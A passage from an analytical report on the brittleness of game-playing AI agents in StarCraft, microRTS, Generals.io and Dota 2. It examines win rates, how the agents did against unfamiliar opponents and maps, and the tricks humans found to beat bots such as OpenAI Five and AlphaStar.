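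LastOrder won 83% of its games against the field of the 2017 AIIDE tournament, but it had trained against bots from that tournament, so the result doesn't show how it would play against unfamiliar opponents. Scott thought its results suggested a deep understanding of its 20 training opponents, but the games he watched did not give him that impression. No one has published a test of LastOrder on held-out opponents like the one for CherryPi, so its record is little evidence either way about brittleness.

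Neither network stayed in the tournament long. LastOrder, CherryPi and SAIDA all withdrew before AIIDE 2019. Iron and Aiur had remained for years without updates, so their results showed how a fixed hand-written bot declines as its rivals improve, but AIIDE has no comparable record for a trained network. In their slides on the 2019 tournament, Churchill and Kelly estimated that SAIDA would have come third. They also said they could not hope to match AlphaStar, because DeepMind's 2018 losses of C$761 million were about twice their university's annual budget.

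### Learned agents in microRTS

MicroRTS is a much simpler game, designed for research. Workers gather resources and build bases and barracks on a small grid, and barracks produce three kinds of fighting unit. Light units are fast and usually beat ranged ones, ranged units beat heavy ones, and heavy units beat light ones. The game has had an annual competition since 2017. Hand-written bots won most of the first five competitions (Goodfriend, 2024, *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*).

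An early learned agent, described in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), won 91% of its games on one 16-by-16 map and came out ahead of every bot in the test pool. It had the most trouble with Droplet, which attacks early with its workers and uses search to plan their moves. Droplet often destroyed the agent's first barracks, which other bots rarely did. The agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources, while Droplet spent its resources on more workers and won.

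The agent usually beat Droplet when the first barracks survived, but it had no good response when the barracks was destroyed, which had rarely happened in training. Because the agent has no rule to correct, the remedy would be more training games in which the barracks is destroyed.

A learned agent released with *Gym-μRTS* also depended on its starting position. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, the October 2026 comparison described earlier, included it in a ranking of fourteen microRTS bots. The agent was among the three strongest on the map where it had trained, but on two maps of the same size with the bases in other places, it lost every game, even against a bot that plays largely at random. It failed on unfamiliar maps rather than against unfamiliar opponents, but its results show that a high win rate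 can be a poor guide to play under slightly different conditions.

Hand-written bots also had odd weaknesses. CoacAI, which won the 2020 competition, lost all ten games against a simple worker rush when it played from one side of that map, but won all ten when it played from the other.

### RAISocketAI and the 2024 winner

In 2023, Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the microRTS competition. It learned with PPO, which changes a policy in small steps towards actions that worked out better than expected. Goodfriend trained a base policy, fine-tuned it in stages, and then trained it further for particular maps, so its skill may not carry over fully to unfamiliar ones. RAISocketAI also regularly beat the two previous winners in Goodfriend's own benchmark, but without the competition's performance limits.

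In the 2026 ranking, RAISocketAI won 91% of its games across three maps, more than any other bot, but its strength depended on the map. Its closest rival overall was TMA, a hand-written bot that won the 2024 competition. The fitted ratings imply that RAISocketAI would beat TMA in about 90% of games on the first map, 56% on the second and 42% on the third. The two played only ten games on each map, so these figures are imprecise, but the first map clearly suited RAISocketAI best.

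TMA has four scripts, which rush or defend with either workers or fighting units. At every step it selects one by simple tests, such as whether it has barracks and how far the enemy is from its base. It does no searching and has no trained parts. Two older hand-written bots, Mayari and CoacAI, were added to the 2024 competition as baselines and finished above TMA in one of the competition's two rankings. A hand-written bot could therefore still win a year after RAISocketAI's victory. But the 2024 result doesn't show that hand-written play had become stronger again, because RAISocketAI beats TMA on most maps in the later ranking.

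### A learned agent that takes commands

The 2026 experiment separated strategy from unit control, which was meant to make a learned agent more flexible. One trained policy controlled all the units and received commands about the economy, the unit mix, whether to attack or defend, and what the workers should do. A bandit algorithm chose these commands. During training, it recorded which combinations of commands won against each opponent. Against an unfamiliar opponent, it compared the behaviour it could observe with that of the training opponents and chose commands that had worked against similar ones.

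For comparison, the researchers trained a plain agent without commands for the same number of steps and against the same kinds of opponents. The table gives each agent's share of decisive games, out of 100 played against each opponent, on one of the training maps. In the last column, the commanded agent kept one set of commands throughout each game, which the researchers had picked as the best fixed set for that opponent in separate test games.

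| Opponent | Met in training | Plain agent | Bandit's commands | Fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| TMA | Yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| *Gym-μRTS* agent | Yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| ObiBotKenobi | No | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| CoacAI | Yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |

ObiBotKenobi, the hand-written runner-up on the public maps of the 2023 competition, ranked somewhat below TMA among all the bots on this map. Yet the plain agent beat TMA every time and ObiBotKenobi only slightly more than half the time, probably because it had practised against TMA but not against ObiBotKenobi. The agent won at least 96% of its games against four other bots that were also absent from training. Those four were weaker, so an unfamiliar opponent seems to have been a serious problem only when it was also strong.

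Through practice, the plain agent had learned a precise way to beat TMA, a predictable bot. It sent its workers to attack at once, and in 99 of 100 games they destroyed TMA's barracks and then its base, at almost exactly the same times in each game. The 100 games followed only six different courses. The plain agent also attacked RAISocketAI with its workers, but RAISocketAI defended better, and the plain agent lost 98 of 100 games.

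The commanded agent did much better against unfamiliar opponents, but its bandit contributed little to the improvement, since the agent built light units against nearly every opponent. For each opponent, some fixed set of commands did about as well as the bandit, and a single set used against all twelve won almost as often as the best set for each. The bandit's only clearly useful change to the army was to order ranged units against CoacAI, which it had faced in training.

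Only some of the other kinds of command affected how the policy played. In a separate test, the researchers changed one command in the middle of a game and compared the result with the unchanged game. Commands about the economy and the mix of units worked, and some decided the game. Against CoacAI, ordering heavy units instead of light ones turned eight wins in eight games into eight losses. But an order to attack did not move the army forward, although that command had a 79% success rate in training. The policy often met the conditions for success by playing as it would have anyway.

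The advantage must therefore have come mostly from the trained policy. During training, it received many random combinations of commands, so it had to practise builds that the plain agent could abandon, which may explain why its unit control held up better against unfamiliar opponents. The plain agent varied its army more from opponent to opponent, but it sometimes chose badly. Against ObiBotKenobi and the *Gym-μRTS* agent, it built mostly ranged units. When the researchers ordered the commanded agent to do the same, that agent won only 11% of its games against ObiBotKenobi and 25% against the *Gym-μRTS* agent.

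### The 2025 Generals.io agent

Generals.io is a browser game played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player tries to capture the opponent's "general", a home cell whose position is hidden at first. Land, castles and the general produce units over time. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, which leaves the player weaker for a while, as expanding does in StarCraft. Players can see only the cells next to their own, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and units.

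Arnold (2026), in *Generals bot competition*, describes coming third among 116 entrants in the one-week phase of an open contest, with little background in training agents to play against each other. Individuals can train competitive agents for the game because it has thousands of human players and takes little compute to simulate.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, built their agent in four stages. They first trained it to copy the moves in 16,320 games involving strong human players. At that point it could beat mediocre players, but its narrow play was easy to exploit. They then used self-play with a reward only for winning. The agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could stop by defending well.

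To correct this, they added rewards for having more land, units and castles than the opponent. The agent then took fewer risks and built up its advantages more gradually. Finally, they trained each new version against its three most recent predecessors. Every pair of versions played 2,000 games, and each row of the table gives one version's win rate against the earlier ones.

| Version | vs human copy | vs self-play | vs added rewards |
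|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68.8% | – | – |
| Added rewards | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| Several predecessors | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

The last stage produced an agent that beat the previous version in 70% of games but did no better against the copy of human play. Straka and Schmid say this stage made the agent more robust to different styles, but the table supports that only for opponents trained in much the same way.

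The final agent reached the top 25 on the public ladder. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written bot, but beat the top five humans only about one time in ten. In a few games it got stuck in dead ends between mountains. It could also fixate on one aim, such as attacking, defending or taking castles. In one game it started capturing castles while an opponent was already attacking it. The added rewards gave castles more weight than land or units, which may have encouraged this, but one game is not enough to tell.

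### The 2026 Generals.io agent

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped the human games, the added rewards and the older opponents from training. Their agent learned from scratch by playing only against its current self, with a reward only for the final result. They first placed the two generals close together, so that even clumsy play sometimes led to a capture, and increased the distance as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, compared with 36 hours on one for the 2025 agent.

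Rewarding only wins therefore need not lead to the over-aggressive play seen in 2025. In a smaller experiment, agents with added rewards led those rewarded only for wins by about 150 Elo points (a measure of relative strength) after one day of training, but by only about 90 after two. The earlier agent may not have trained long enough to get past all-out attack. However, the experiment measured strength against related agents and did not test any of them against good human defenders.

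Straka and colleagues played the public with a version of the agent whose network parameters were averaged over roughly the last thousand training iterations. They expected averaging to preserve responses to opponents that the agent no longer met in self-play. After the early part of training, the averaged version won an average of about 59% of games against the latest one. This shows it was stronger, but games between two versions of the same agent can't confirm that the preserved responses were the reason.

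From April to June 2026, the agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder without any further training. It won 946 of them, or 82.5%, and came first in all ten weekly standings. Against human opponents, its win rate fell steadily as their ratings rose:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |

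The agent also won most of its games against the two highest-rated humans. Including some games played after the two months, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu 32–18. It won all thirteen rated games against Human.exe and beat the 2025 agent 22–1, with the one loss caused by a connection failure.

### Did anyone find a repeatable way to win?

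The ladder record contains no clear sign that any opponent found a reliable way to beat the agent. Straka and colleagues list 24 opponents who played it at least ten times during the two months, and none won more games than they lost. The closest were I Got Smoke, with four wins in ten games, and KyIe VaIentine, with nine in 21. These samples are too small to rule out that either player had found such a method. The agent lost only 32 of the remaining 346 games, which were against opponents who each played it fewer than ten times.

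Mithraaaa had by far the best chance to find a reliable way to beat the agent, which did not change, because 249 games in two months is more than enough to study it. A player who had found one late in those games would probably have kept using it, but Mithraaaa won only two of seven further games over the next three months. Shimatetsu won one of eight. These results are much better evidence than single games against strangers, because both players were strong and had time to adapt.

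A winning plan was also harder to repeat in Generals.io than it would be in microRTS, because each Generals.io game uses a newly generated map with the generals in new positions. The plain microRTS agent could send its workers along nearly the same path to TMA's base every time, whereas a Generals.io player would need a plan that worked on almost any map. New maps therefore protect an agent from memorised attacks, although they would not prevent opponents from exploiting a general weakness such as poor defence against feints.

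People on the ladder were mostly trying to win their next game, and the site chose their opponents, so few had reason to lose dozens of games testing strange plans that might expose a flaw in the agent. The evaluation consisted of these ladder games and matches with older bots, with no opponent trained specifically to beat the frozen agent. Straka and colleagues have released replays of all 1,147 games, including the 201 losses, so other players can still look for a pattern.

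## How do human players find and use a bot's weaknesses?

Players on a ladder usually want to win their next game, but some people set out to find a bot's faults. They look for a reaction that seems automatic, try to provoke it again, and plan a game around it. If the plan works, they repeat it, and others copy it from replays or forum posts. The bot's author may then repair the fault, sometimes creating another. Most documented cases show only part of this process. Čertický and colleagues thought that the hand-written bots of 2017 were still quite vulnerable to human players, who can spot a pattern and exploit it within a single match.

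### The Sejong University matches

In October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul held an event where three humans each played one game against each of three bots. Two of the bots, ZZZKBot and tscmoo, were mostly hand-written and had come first and second at CIG that year. A laboratory at the university had designed the third, MJBot, to beat novice and middle-level humans.

| Player | ZZZKBot | tscmoo | MJBot |
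|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (rated about 1100) | Lost | Lost | Won |
| Middle level (about 1500) | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Byung-Gu Song, professional | Won | Won | Won |

The novice's win over MJBot means little, because a programming bug stopped the bot from finishing the game. Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, reports a fourth win for Song and lists Facebook's CherryPi among Song's opponents. Tyson (2017) reported that the four games took 27 minutes in total and the shortest took four and a half minutes, although one bot gave 19,000 orders a minute.

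These results mostly compare skill. Nobody played the same bot twice, so nobody could find a weakness in one game and use it in the next. The middle-level player lost to ZZZKBot, which had only a few rush strategies. A player at that level might well have learned to stop those rushes after several games, but the event did not test this.

### One Zergling and a whole army

Čertický and colleagues describe another match, in which a human did exploit a repeated reaction by a bot they do not name. The player noticed that one of the bot's units chased his Zergling whenever it came close. He then ran the Zergling past the bot's army, which followed it all over the map while he prepared his own army for the final attack.

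One possible explanation in the paper is that the bot was using a combat simulator. Eleven of the fifteen bots in the paper's survey used simulations of some kind. A combat simulator plays out a fight between the two sides' units to predict the winner, and the bot attacks if its side wins. An army always beats a single Zergling, so the bot would always attack one.

Human players can exploit a bot's combat simulator by running away from fights that it correctly predicts the bot would win. CherryPi's simulator, for example, assumed that enemy units would attack whatever was closest to them. A simulated Zergling would therefore run into the army and die, while a real one controlled by a human runs away. The army chases it, and the simulator keeps predicting the same win. The prediction doesn't account for how long the chase has lasted or what else the army could have done in that time.

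Suppose the bot has 20 fighting units, the human has ten of equal strength, and each side produces one more every six seconds. The bot should attack at once, while it has twice as many. If its army instead spends two minutes chasing the Zergling, the bot will have 40 units and the human 30. The bot would lose most of its advantage even if the simulator were right at all 2,880 steps in those two minutes.

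An expert human in the bot's position would soon realise what is happening and call off the chase. A bot's author could add a rule that ends any chase after a few seconds, but the human opponent could then bring the Zergling back each time the army turned away, or send it to kill workers while the army ignored it. A more general fix would have the bot compare the chase with other uses of its army. That requires predicting the next few minutes of the game, which is much harder than predicting one fight.

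### How bot authors prepare for each other

Bot authors also study their rivals, but they have to write what they learn into a program. They can watch replays and read the source code that AIIDE publishes after each tournament, then try out a counter on the SSCAIT ladder before the next tournament. They can upload a new version to the ladder at any time and, like viewers, vote on which bots play next, so they can test an update against a particular opponent. By 2017, authors were updating five or six bots a day, compared with no more than two a week in 2015. Čertický and colleagues thought the voting may have contributed to the increase.

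Bruce Nielsen prepared Locutus, the winner of AIIDE 2019, both for particular rivals and for bots in general. He told the organisers that he gave it either a fixed opening or plenty of training data for each returning bot. For many of the new bots, he guessed which strategies Locutus should try first. He also included some "cheese" openings to exploit common weaknesses in bots. These are tricks meant to win before the opponent works out how to respond. Some hid buildings near the enemy base, and others used transports to drop units behind the enemy's defences.

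Locutus's success therefore partly reflects how well Nielsen knew the other bots' weaknesses. He had never tested it against humans, who might not share them. But Locutus was also good at the basics. *AIIDE 2019 what Steamhammer learned* shows that Steamhammer tried 45 openings against it and won only 3% of 100 games, so a large collection of openings did not help much.

Sometimes the best way to prepare a bot for a known opponent is to stop it from experimenting. For AIIDE 2022, Jay Scott set Steamhammer to use the same very defensive opening in every game against UAlbertaBot, which always rushed, and Steamhammer won 96% of 200 games. His advice to the bot for other opponents was less reliable. One opening that had done well against McRave in earlier games won only two of seven in the tournament.

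Publishing a bot's source code helps authors find its weaknesses, but it can also spread them to other bots. By 2017, more than ten other bots were based on UAlbertaBot, and several entrants in the 2018 AIIDE tournament were based on Locutus. *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned* reports that against one of these, BlueBlueSky, Aiur won 43% of the 51 games in which it built cannons next to its opponent's base, but none of the 50 in which it used other openings. Aiur had somewhat similar results against other bots based on Locutus, which suggests that they had inherited the same weakness. The cannon opening worked best on small maps, and on maps with four starting positions it won only 30% of games against BlueBlueSky.

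### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

*Dota 2* has fuller records of humans trying to exploit a learned agent's weaknesses. It is a real-time game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero rather than an army. Weak computer-controlled units called creeps march towards each base, and defensive towers protect the route. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower.

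OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 mainly by self-play and brought it to The International, the game's world championship, in August 2017. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the professional Pajkatt lost his series against the bot 2–1 but won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight, then used the wand and other items to restore his health. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played anyone with an early wand.

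The developers had allowed only a few dozen combinations of items in training, so they added Pajkatt's to the list and trained the bot further. Within four days it had beaten three other leading players, Arteezy, Sumail and Dendi, by a combined score of 18–0 in their main matches. Sumail noticed that it had learned to cast spells from outside the opponent's view, which stops the opponent's wand from charging. The developers had not known this rule.

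During the same week, a new version of the bot lost a lot of health at the start of each game, and the developers considered going back to the old one. They then found that the new version was luring other copies of the bot into attacking too aggressively. They used the older version for the opening moments until further self-play had taught the bot to resist the lure.

The organisers then let people at the event play the bot, with a prize for each of the first 50 to beat it. Hypertext (2017) reported that players had claimed every prize by the end of the night, and Dot Esports noted that the winners were not professionals. Players had over 1,000 games in which to beat it by any means they could find. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three groups:

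| Method | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Creep pulling | The player repeatedly got the bot's creeps to chase him as they appeared, until dozens were following him around the map and the bot's tower gradually fell |
| Faster movement | The player bought two cheap items that made him much faster than the bot, killed it early and used the lead to kill it again |
| Early spells | The player landed three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the very start |

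One prize winner told other players on Reddit that the general strategy was to take the first tower. Creep pulling was one way to do this, and it clearly shows brittleness because a competent player would have stopped it. The early kill is weaker evidence of brittleness because it might have worked against a good human as well. OpenAI said that the kill took a lot of skill and that the players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, near the top of the public rankings. One player tried to distract the bot by rushing at it with his courier, a unit that normally carries items, but this failed.

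OpenAI expected to be able to fix these faults as it had fixed the one Pajkatt found, by adding the missing situations to training. It didn't think this would be enough for the full ten-player game, where such situations would come up all the time.

### Repairs during training for the full game

In an early exercise in 2017, a bot had to chase and kill a hero controlled by a human. Peng (2018) reports in *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* that humans escaped by moving in ways the bot had not met in training. The developers then varied the training by making heroes sometimes speed up, slow down or become unable to move, and the bot began to beat humans regularly.

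The same approach had a side effect in OpenAI Five, the later system that controlled a whole team. Its heroes avoided Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a large reward when killed, because attacking it was too dangerous. The developers randomised Roshan's health so that the heroes would sometimes meet it when it was weak. This taught them to attack it, but also to check its health and try to kill it whenever they could, which was useful in training but wasted too much time in real games.

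OpenAI Five's trouble with invisibility lasted much longer. In a 2018 match, a team of former professionals and commentators several times used invisibility to escape from the bot with little resistance. OpenAI knew about the problem and was working on it. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* also describes a hero that stood still when a human blocked its path, rather than trying to escape.

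Knowing about a weakness did not guarantee a win. In April 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning world champions. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose their heroes to exploit the bot's supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play. OG lost 2–0. That January, the professional player MaNa had beaten a version of DeepMind's AlphaStar by exploiting a flaw in how it managed its units, but OG had only two games to find a similar flaw.

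### The 2019 public trial

A few days later, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for just over three days. OpenAI (2019) said it had known that clever strategies could beat the one-on-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also beat the new system. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the more than 100 heroes, and some items were banned. OpenAI Five did not learn during the trial, so teams could repeat whatever worked.

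OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 29 of the 3,193 human teams won at least one game. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that humans abandoned, sometimes before play had really begun, as wins for the bot. Without those games, the bot's win rate was still 99.0%.

One team won ten games. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams won three games in a row, but the 28 teams would then have needed at least 34 wins. Two such teams would be possible if the other 26 won only once each.

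The team that won ten games against OpenAI Five used the same plan throughout, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Its players attacked along separate lanes and avoided full-team fights. They killed enemy creeps before the creeps reached their base, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so the players bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once they could reach it.

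This plan avoided large group battles, which OpenAI Five was best at and, according to Berner and colleagues, relied on heavily. It also exploited the bot's trouble with invisibility, which players had seen the year before. A competent human team would have returned to defend its Ancient, so these losses show brittleness. Ten wins with one plan are also better evidence of a real weakness than ten wins by ten different teams, any of which might have been lucky.

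The 99.4% win rate is weaker evidence of whether a determined opponent could exploit OpenAI Five, because each team played it only 2.3 times on average, which left little time to find a weakness and practise using it. Winning also took skill, as the players who won had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Even the teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games.

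Players shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had catalogued every weakness but found no easy exploits like those that work against hand-written bots. The pace of human wins supports this. The first win came after 459 games, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000. The other 26 won their first game in the next 6,257, or about four new winning teams per 1,000 games. If someone had posted a trick that anyone could use, the rate should have risen much more. But the trial may have ended before other teams could master the ten-win team's plan.

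Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses came from hand-written rules, which controlled the order in which heroes bought items and the courier that delivered them. Brockman acknowledged that more training would not fix these rules, but he thought the system could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI held no further public matches, so the ten-win team never got to try its plan against a version with more training.

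## What did people find when they played AlphaStar?

DeepMind never let the public play the same copy of AlphaStar repeatedly, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five for three days. Humans played AlphaStar in eleven exhibition games in the winter of 2018–19, in about 360 anonymous games on the public ladder the following summer, and at a fan convention that November. Very few of them knowingly played the same agent twice. The games are therefore much better evidence of how strong AlphaStar was than of how easily a determined opponent could have exploited it.

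### The December 2018 matches

DeepMind invited two professionals from the club Team Liquid to its London offices. Dario "TLO" Wünsch lost 5–0 to AlphaStar on 12 December, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost 5–0 a week later. The dates come from *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts.

In all ten games, both sides played Protoss on a single map, Catalyst. DeepMind had trained its agents for one race to save time and make its internal results less noisy. MaNa normally plays Protoss and was, by DeepMind's account, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally plays Zerg. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* reports that TLO put himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but not at professional level. AlphaStar therefore beat a professional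 at his own race only in the five games against MaNa.

The Escapist objected to DeepMind's statement that the matches had no game restrictions, because the humans had to play the one match-up AlphaStar knew. The narrow format also kept many unfamiliar situations out of the games. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that DeepMind had once accidentally tested the agents on other maps, where they played decently but not as well as on Catalyst.

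Each game was against a different agent. DeepMind had trained a league of several hundred agents and chose the players from its Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit. Some agents had an extra reward for building a particular unit, so they differed in style as well as strength.

This gives the same protection as random mixing in the rush, expand and defend example. TLO and MaNa were in effect playing a team of specialists, and whatever they learned about one might not apply to the next. Their losses show that the team was very strong against players facing each agent for the first time, but not how long any one agent would have kept winning against a professional who could play it again.

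The unfamiliarity also worked against the humans. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) quotes a message in which TLO defended MaNa's play, saying it is difficult to face an opponent that you have never met and that plays completely differently from a human. MaNa told DeepMind he had realised how much his game relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Some of his usual methods didn't work on AlphaStar, and he had no time to develop others.

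Five games are a small sample. Agents that beat MaNa only 55% of the time would still win five in a row about one time in twenty.

Some of AlphaStar's play looked wrong by human standards. PCGamesN noted that in the games against TLO, AlphaStar repeatedly attacked up ramps, where the defender has the advantage, and failed to wall off its base early. It also built far more workers than usual. AlphaStar won all of these games, so it is hard to call any of these habits a weakness. MaNa copied the extra workers in his next game against AlphaStar and thought they had helped.

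### Did AlphaStar win by strategy or by speed?

If AlphaStar won in December mainly because it controlled units faster, the results provide little evidence of how it would have handled an unfamiliar plan.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But these averages don't show when the actions took place. Korzekwa found that in the second game, MaNa's fastest five seconds came early, while he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds came during battle, and nearly every action was useful.

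Korzekwa then measured peak action rates in fifteen replays of games between professionals. In battle, the players usually reached 200 to 350 actions a minute over five seconds. After discounting repeated clicks and orders to buildings, he could not confidently identify anyone above 400 to 450. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 in battle fourteen times and over 500 six times. DeepMind later added a note to its announcement acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded both players'. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found this harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics had assumed. Deciding which actions belonged to a battle required judgement, and he is not an expert player.

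In one game, AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, mobile ranged units that can learn to teleport short distances. MaNa had Immortals, slow and heavily armoured units that normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar surrounded him and fought on three sides at once, which the commentators thought no human could do, according to *DeepMind’s AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*. Attacking Immortals with Stalkers would usually be a strategic mistake for a human, but AlphaStar's fast unit control made it a good plan.

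MaNa thought unit control had decided the series, since few games had depended on a difficult decision. If he was right, the December wins are weak evidence of strategic strength. They don't show that AlphaStar's strategy was bad either, because it seldom needed good strategy to win.

The version that played on the ladder in 2019 had much stricter limits. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera counted as an action. In a smaller training experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that lowering the limit made agents weaker, as expected, but so did raising it. They suggest that faster agents may have spent their training refining unit control instead of learning a range of strategies. If so, superhuman speed can reduce the range of strategies an agent learns, as well as hide how narrow that range is.

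### The game of 24 January 2019

DeepMind kept the December results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against an agent he hadn't played before. The December agents could see everything within their units' sight across the whole map at once. The new agent had to move a camera, as a human does, and could see full details only for what was on its screen.

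AlphaStar began well. Its Oracles, fast aircraft that kill workers, raided MaNa's base, and it dealt with the small force he sent in return. Viewers who studied the replay thought it then had the higher income and the stronger army. Most of that army was Stalkers.

MaNa loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar brought its whole army back to deal with them. MaNa picked the Immortals up and flew out of sight, then came back and dropped them again. Each time, AlphaStar's army turned round and followed. It never left a few Stalkers to defend the base while the rest crossed the map, although it had enough to do both.

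AlphaStar had other good options. It could have built a Phoenix, a fast fighter aircraft, to shoot down the transport, but it kept building Oracles, which cannot attack aircraft. It could also have attacked MaNa's base while some of his Immortals were away.

The drops gave MaNa time to add more Immortals and upgrade his weapons, while AlphaStar kept to its basic units. When he attacked, AlphaStar's Stalkers moved about indecisively near its second base and then lost the battle, which decided the game. Korzekwa describes MaNa as exploiting a "blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly". A viewer commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* attributed the loss to the repeated Immortal drops, which had "broken it".

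MaNa's trick closely resembled the one in which a lone Zergling led a bot's army around the map, but AlphaStar had learned its response from training games, so there was no hand-written rule to correct.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, quoted in *DeepMind’s AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*, thought the loss showed that AlphaStar's policy was brittle and failed once a human pushed it "out of its comfort zone". The game fits this report's definition of brittleness, because a competent player would have recognised the drops and stopped them. But it was only one game, and the agent that played it differed in several ways from those that had won in December.

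### Three explanations for the loss

Korzekwa considers three possible causes: the agent couldn't handle the camera, it hadn't trained for long enough, or AlphaStar had always had exploitable flaws and MaNa had learned how to find one. He mainly suspects the first two.

Having to move a camera would explain some of what happened. Korzekwa noticed that this agent was worse than the earlier ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. Splitting an army is harder for an agent that has to look away from one group of units to command another. Its Stalkers also fought less well than in December, so a plan that had beaten Immortals then may no longer have worked.

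Even with the camera, the agent noticed the drops every time, but it responded badly. DeepMind had also trained two new agents, one with the camera and one without, and the one with the camera became almost as strong.

One possible explanation for the January loss is that the agent had trained too little. It had trained for seven days, which Korzekwa puts at about as long as the December agents that beat TLO and half as long as those that beat MaNa. He calculated from a DeepMind chart that the agents used against TLO had lost 94% of their internal games against the agents used against MaNa, so an extra week of training made a great difference.

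This comparison may overstate how weak the January agent was. The agents that played TLO came from a league that was only about a week old, while the January agent spent its seven days training against the existing league, so it had much stronger opponents to learn from. DeepMind gave the version with the camera an internal rating of over 7,000. On DeepMind's chart, the agents that beat MaNa are rated nearly 7,000 and those that beat TLO about 5,500. By this measure, the agents MaNa lost to in December were about as strong as the one he beat in January.

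The internal rating could be misleading, since it came from games within the league. If few agents there used a transport to harass the same base repeatedly, an agent could reach 7,000 without learning to stop it. This points towards the third explanation, that the flaw had been there from the start. MaNa had met five agents by then and had some idea of what to try. Korzekwa admitted he could not rule this out, because nobody outside DeepMind could see which tactics the agents had met in training. He also thought later ladder games suggested that AlphaStar's agents tended not to learn defences against such tricks.

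The December games give a little evidence on the other side. Several of those agents built Phoenixes, and according to one viewer's account of the fifth game against MaNa, a Phoenix kept his Warp Prism from interfering with AlphaStar's attack. At least one agent may therefore have been able to counter the Warp Prism. If so, only some agents in the league had the flaw, and changing agents after every game would hide that kind of weakness.

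David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, said after the game that it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, the different opponents in training or something else. MaNa could have helped narrow it down by trying the same drops against the five agents that had beaten him, and then against an agent that had trained with the camera for longer. DeepMind published replays of the games, but there is no public record of such a test.

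The third explanation seems stronger than Korzekwa allowed. Less training or a narrower camera view could easily have made the agent weaker in general, but a generally weaker agent would probably make many different mistakes. This one kept making the same mistake, while playing the rest of the game well enough to take an early lead. The camera may have made the mistake more likely, but the agent could still have avoided it.

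### The 2019 ladder trial

In July 2019, Blizzard and DeepMind announced that players on the European ladder might meet AlphaStar if they agreed to take part. Most agreed. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, and Blizzard's usual system chose its opponents and the maps. It now had to use the camera and play within the stricter limits on its actions. It also played all three races now, with one neural network for each, so DeepMind could no longer switch to a different agent after every game, as it had in December.

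Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar at three stages. The first version had only learned to imitate human games. The other two had also trained in the league, for 27 and 44 days.

| Version | Games per race | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 84% |
| After 27 days | 60 | 99.5% |
| After 44 days (final) | 30 | 99.8% |

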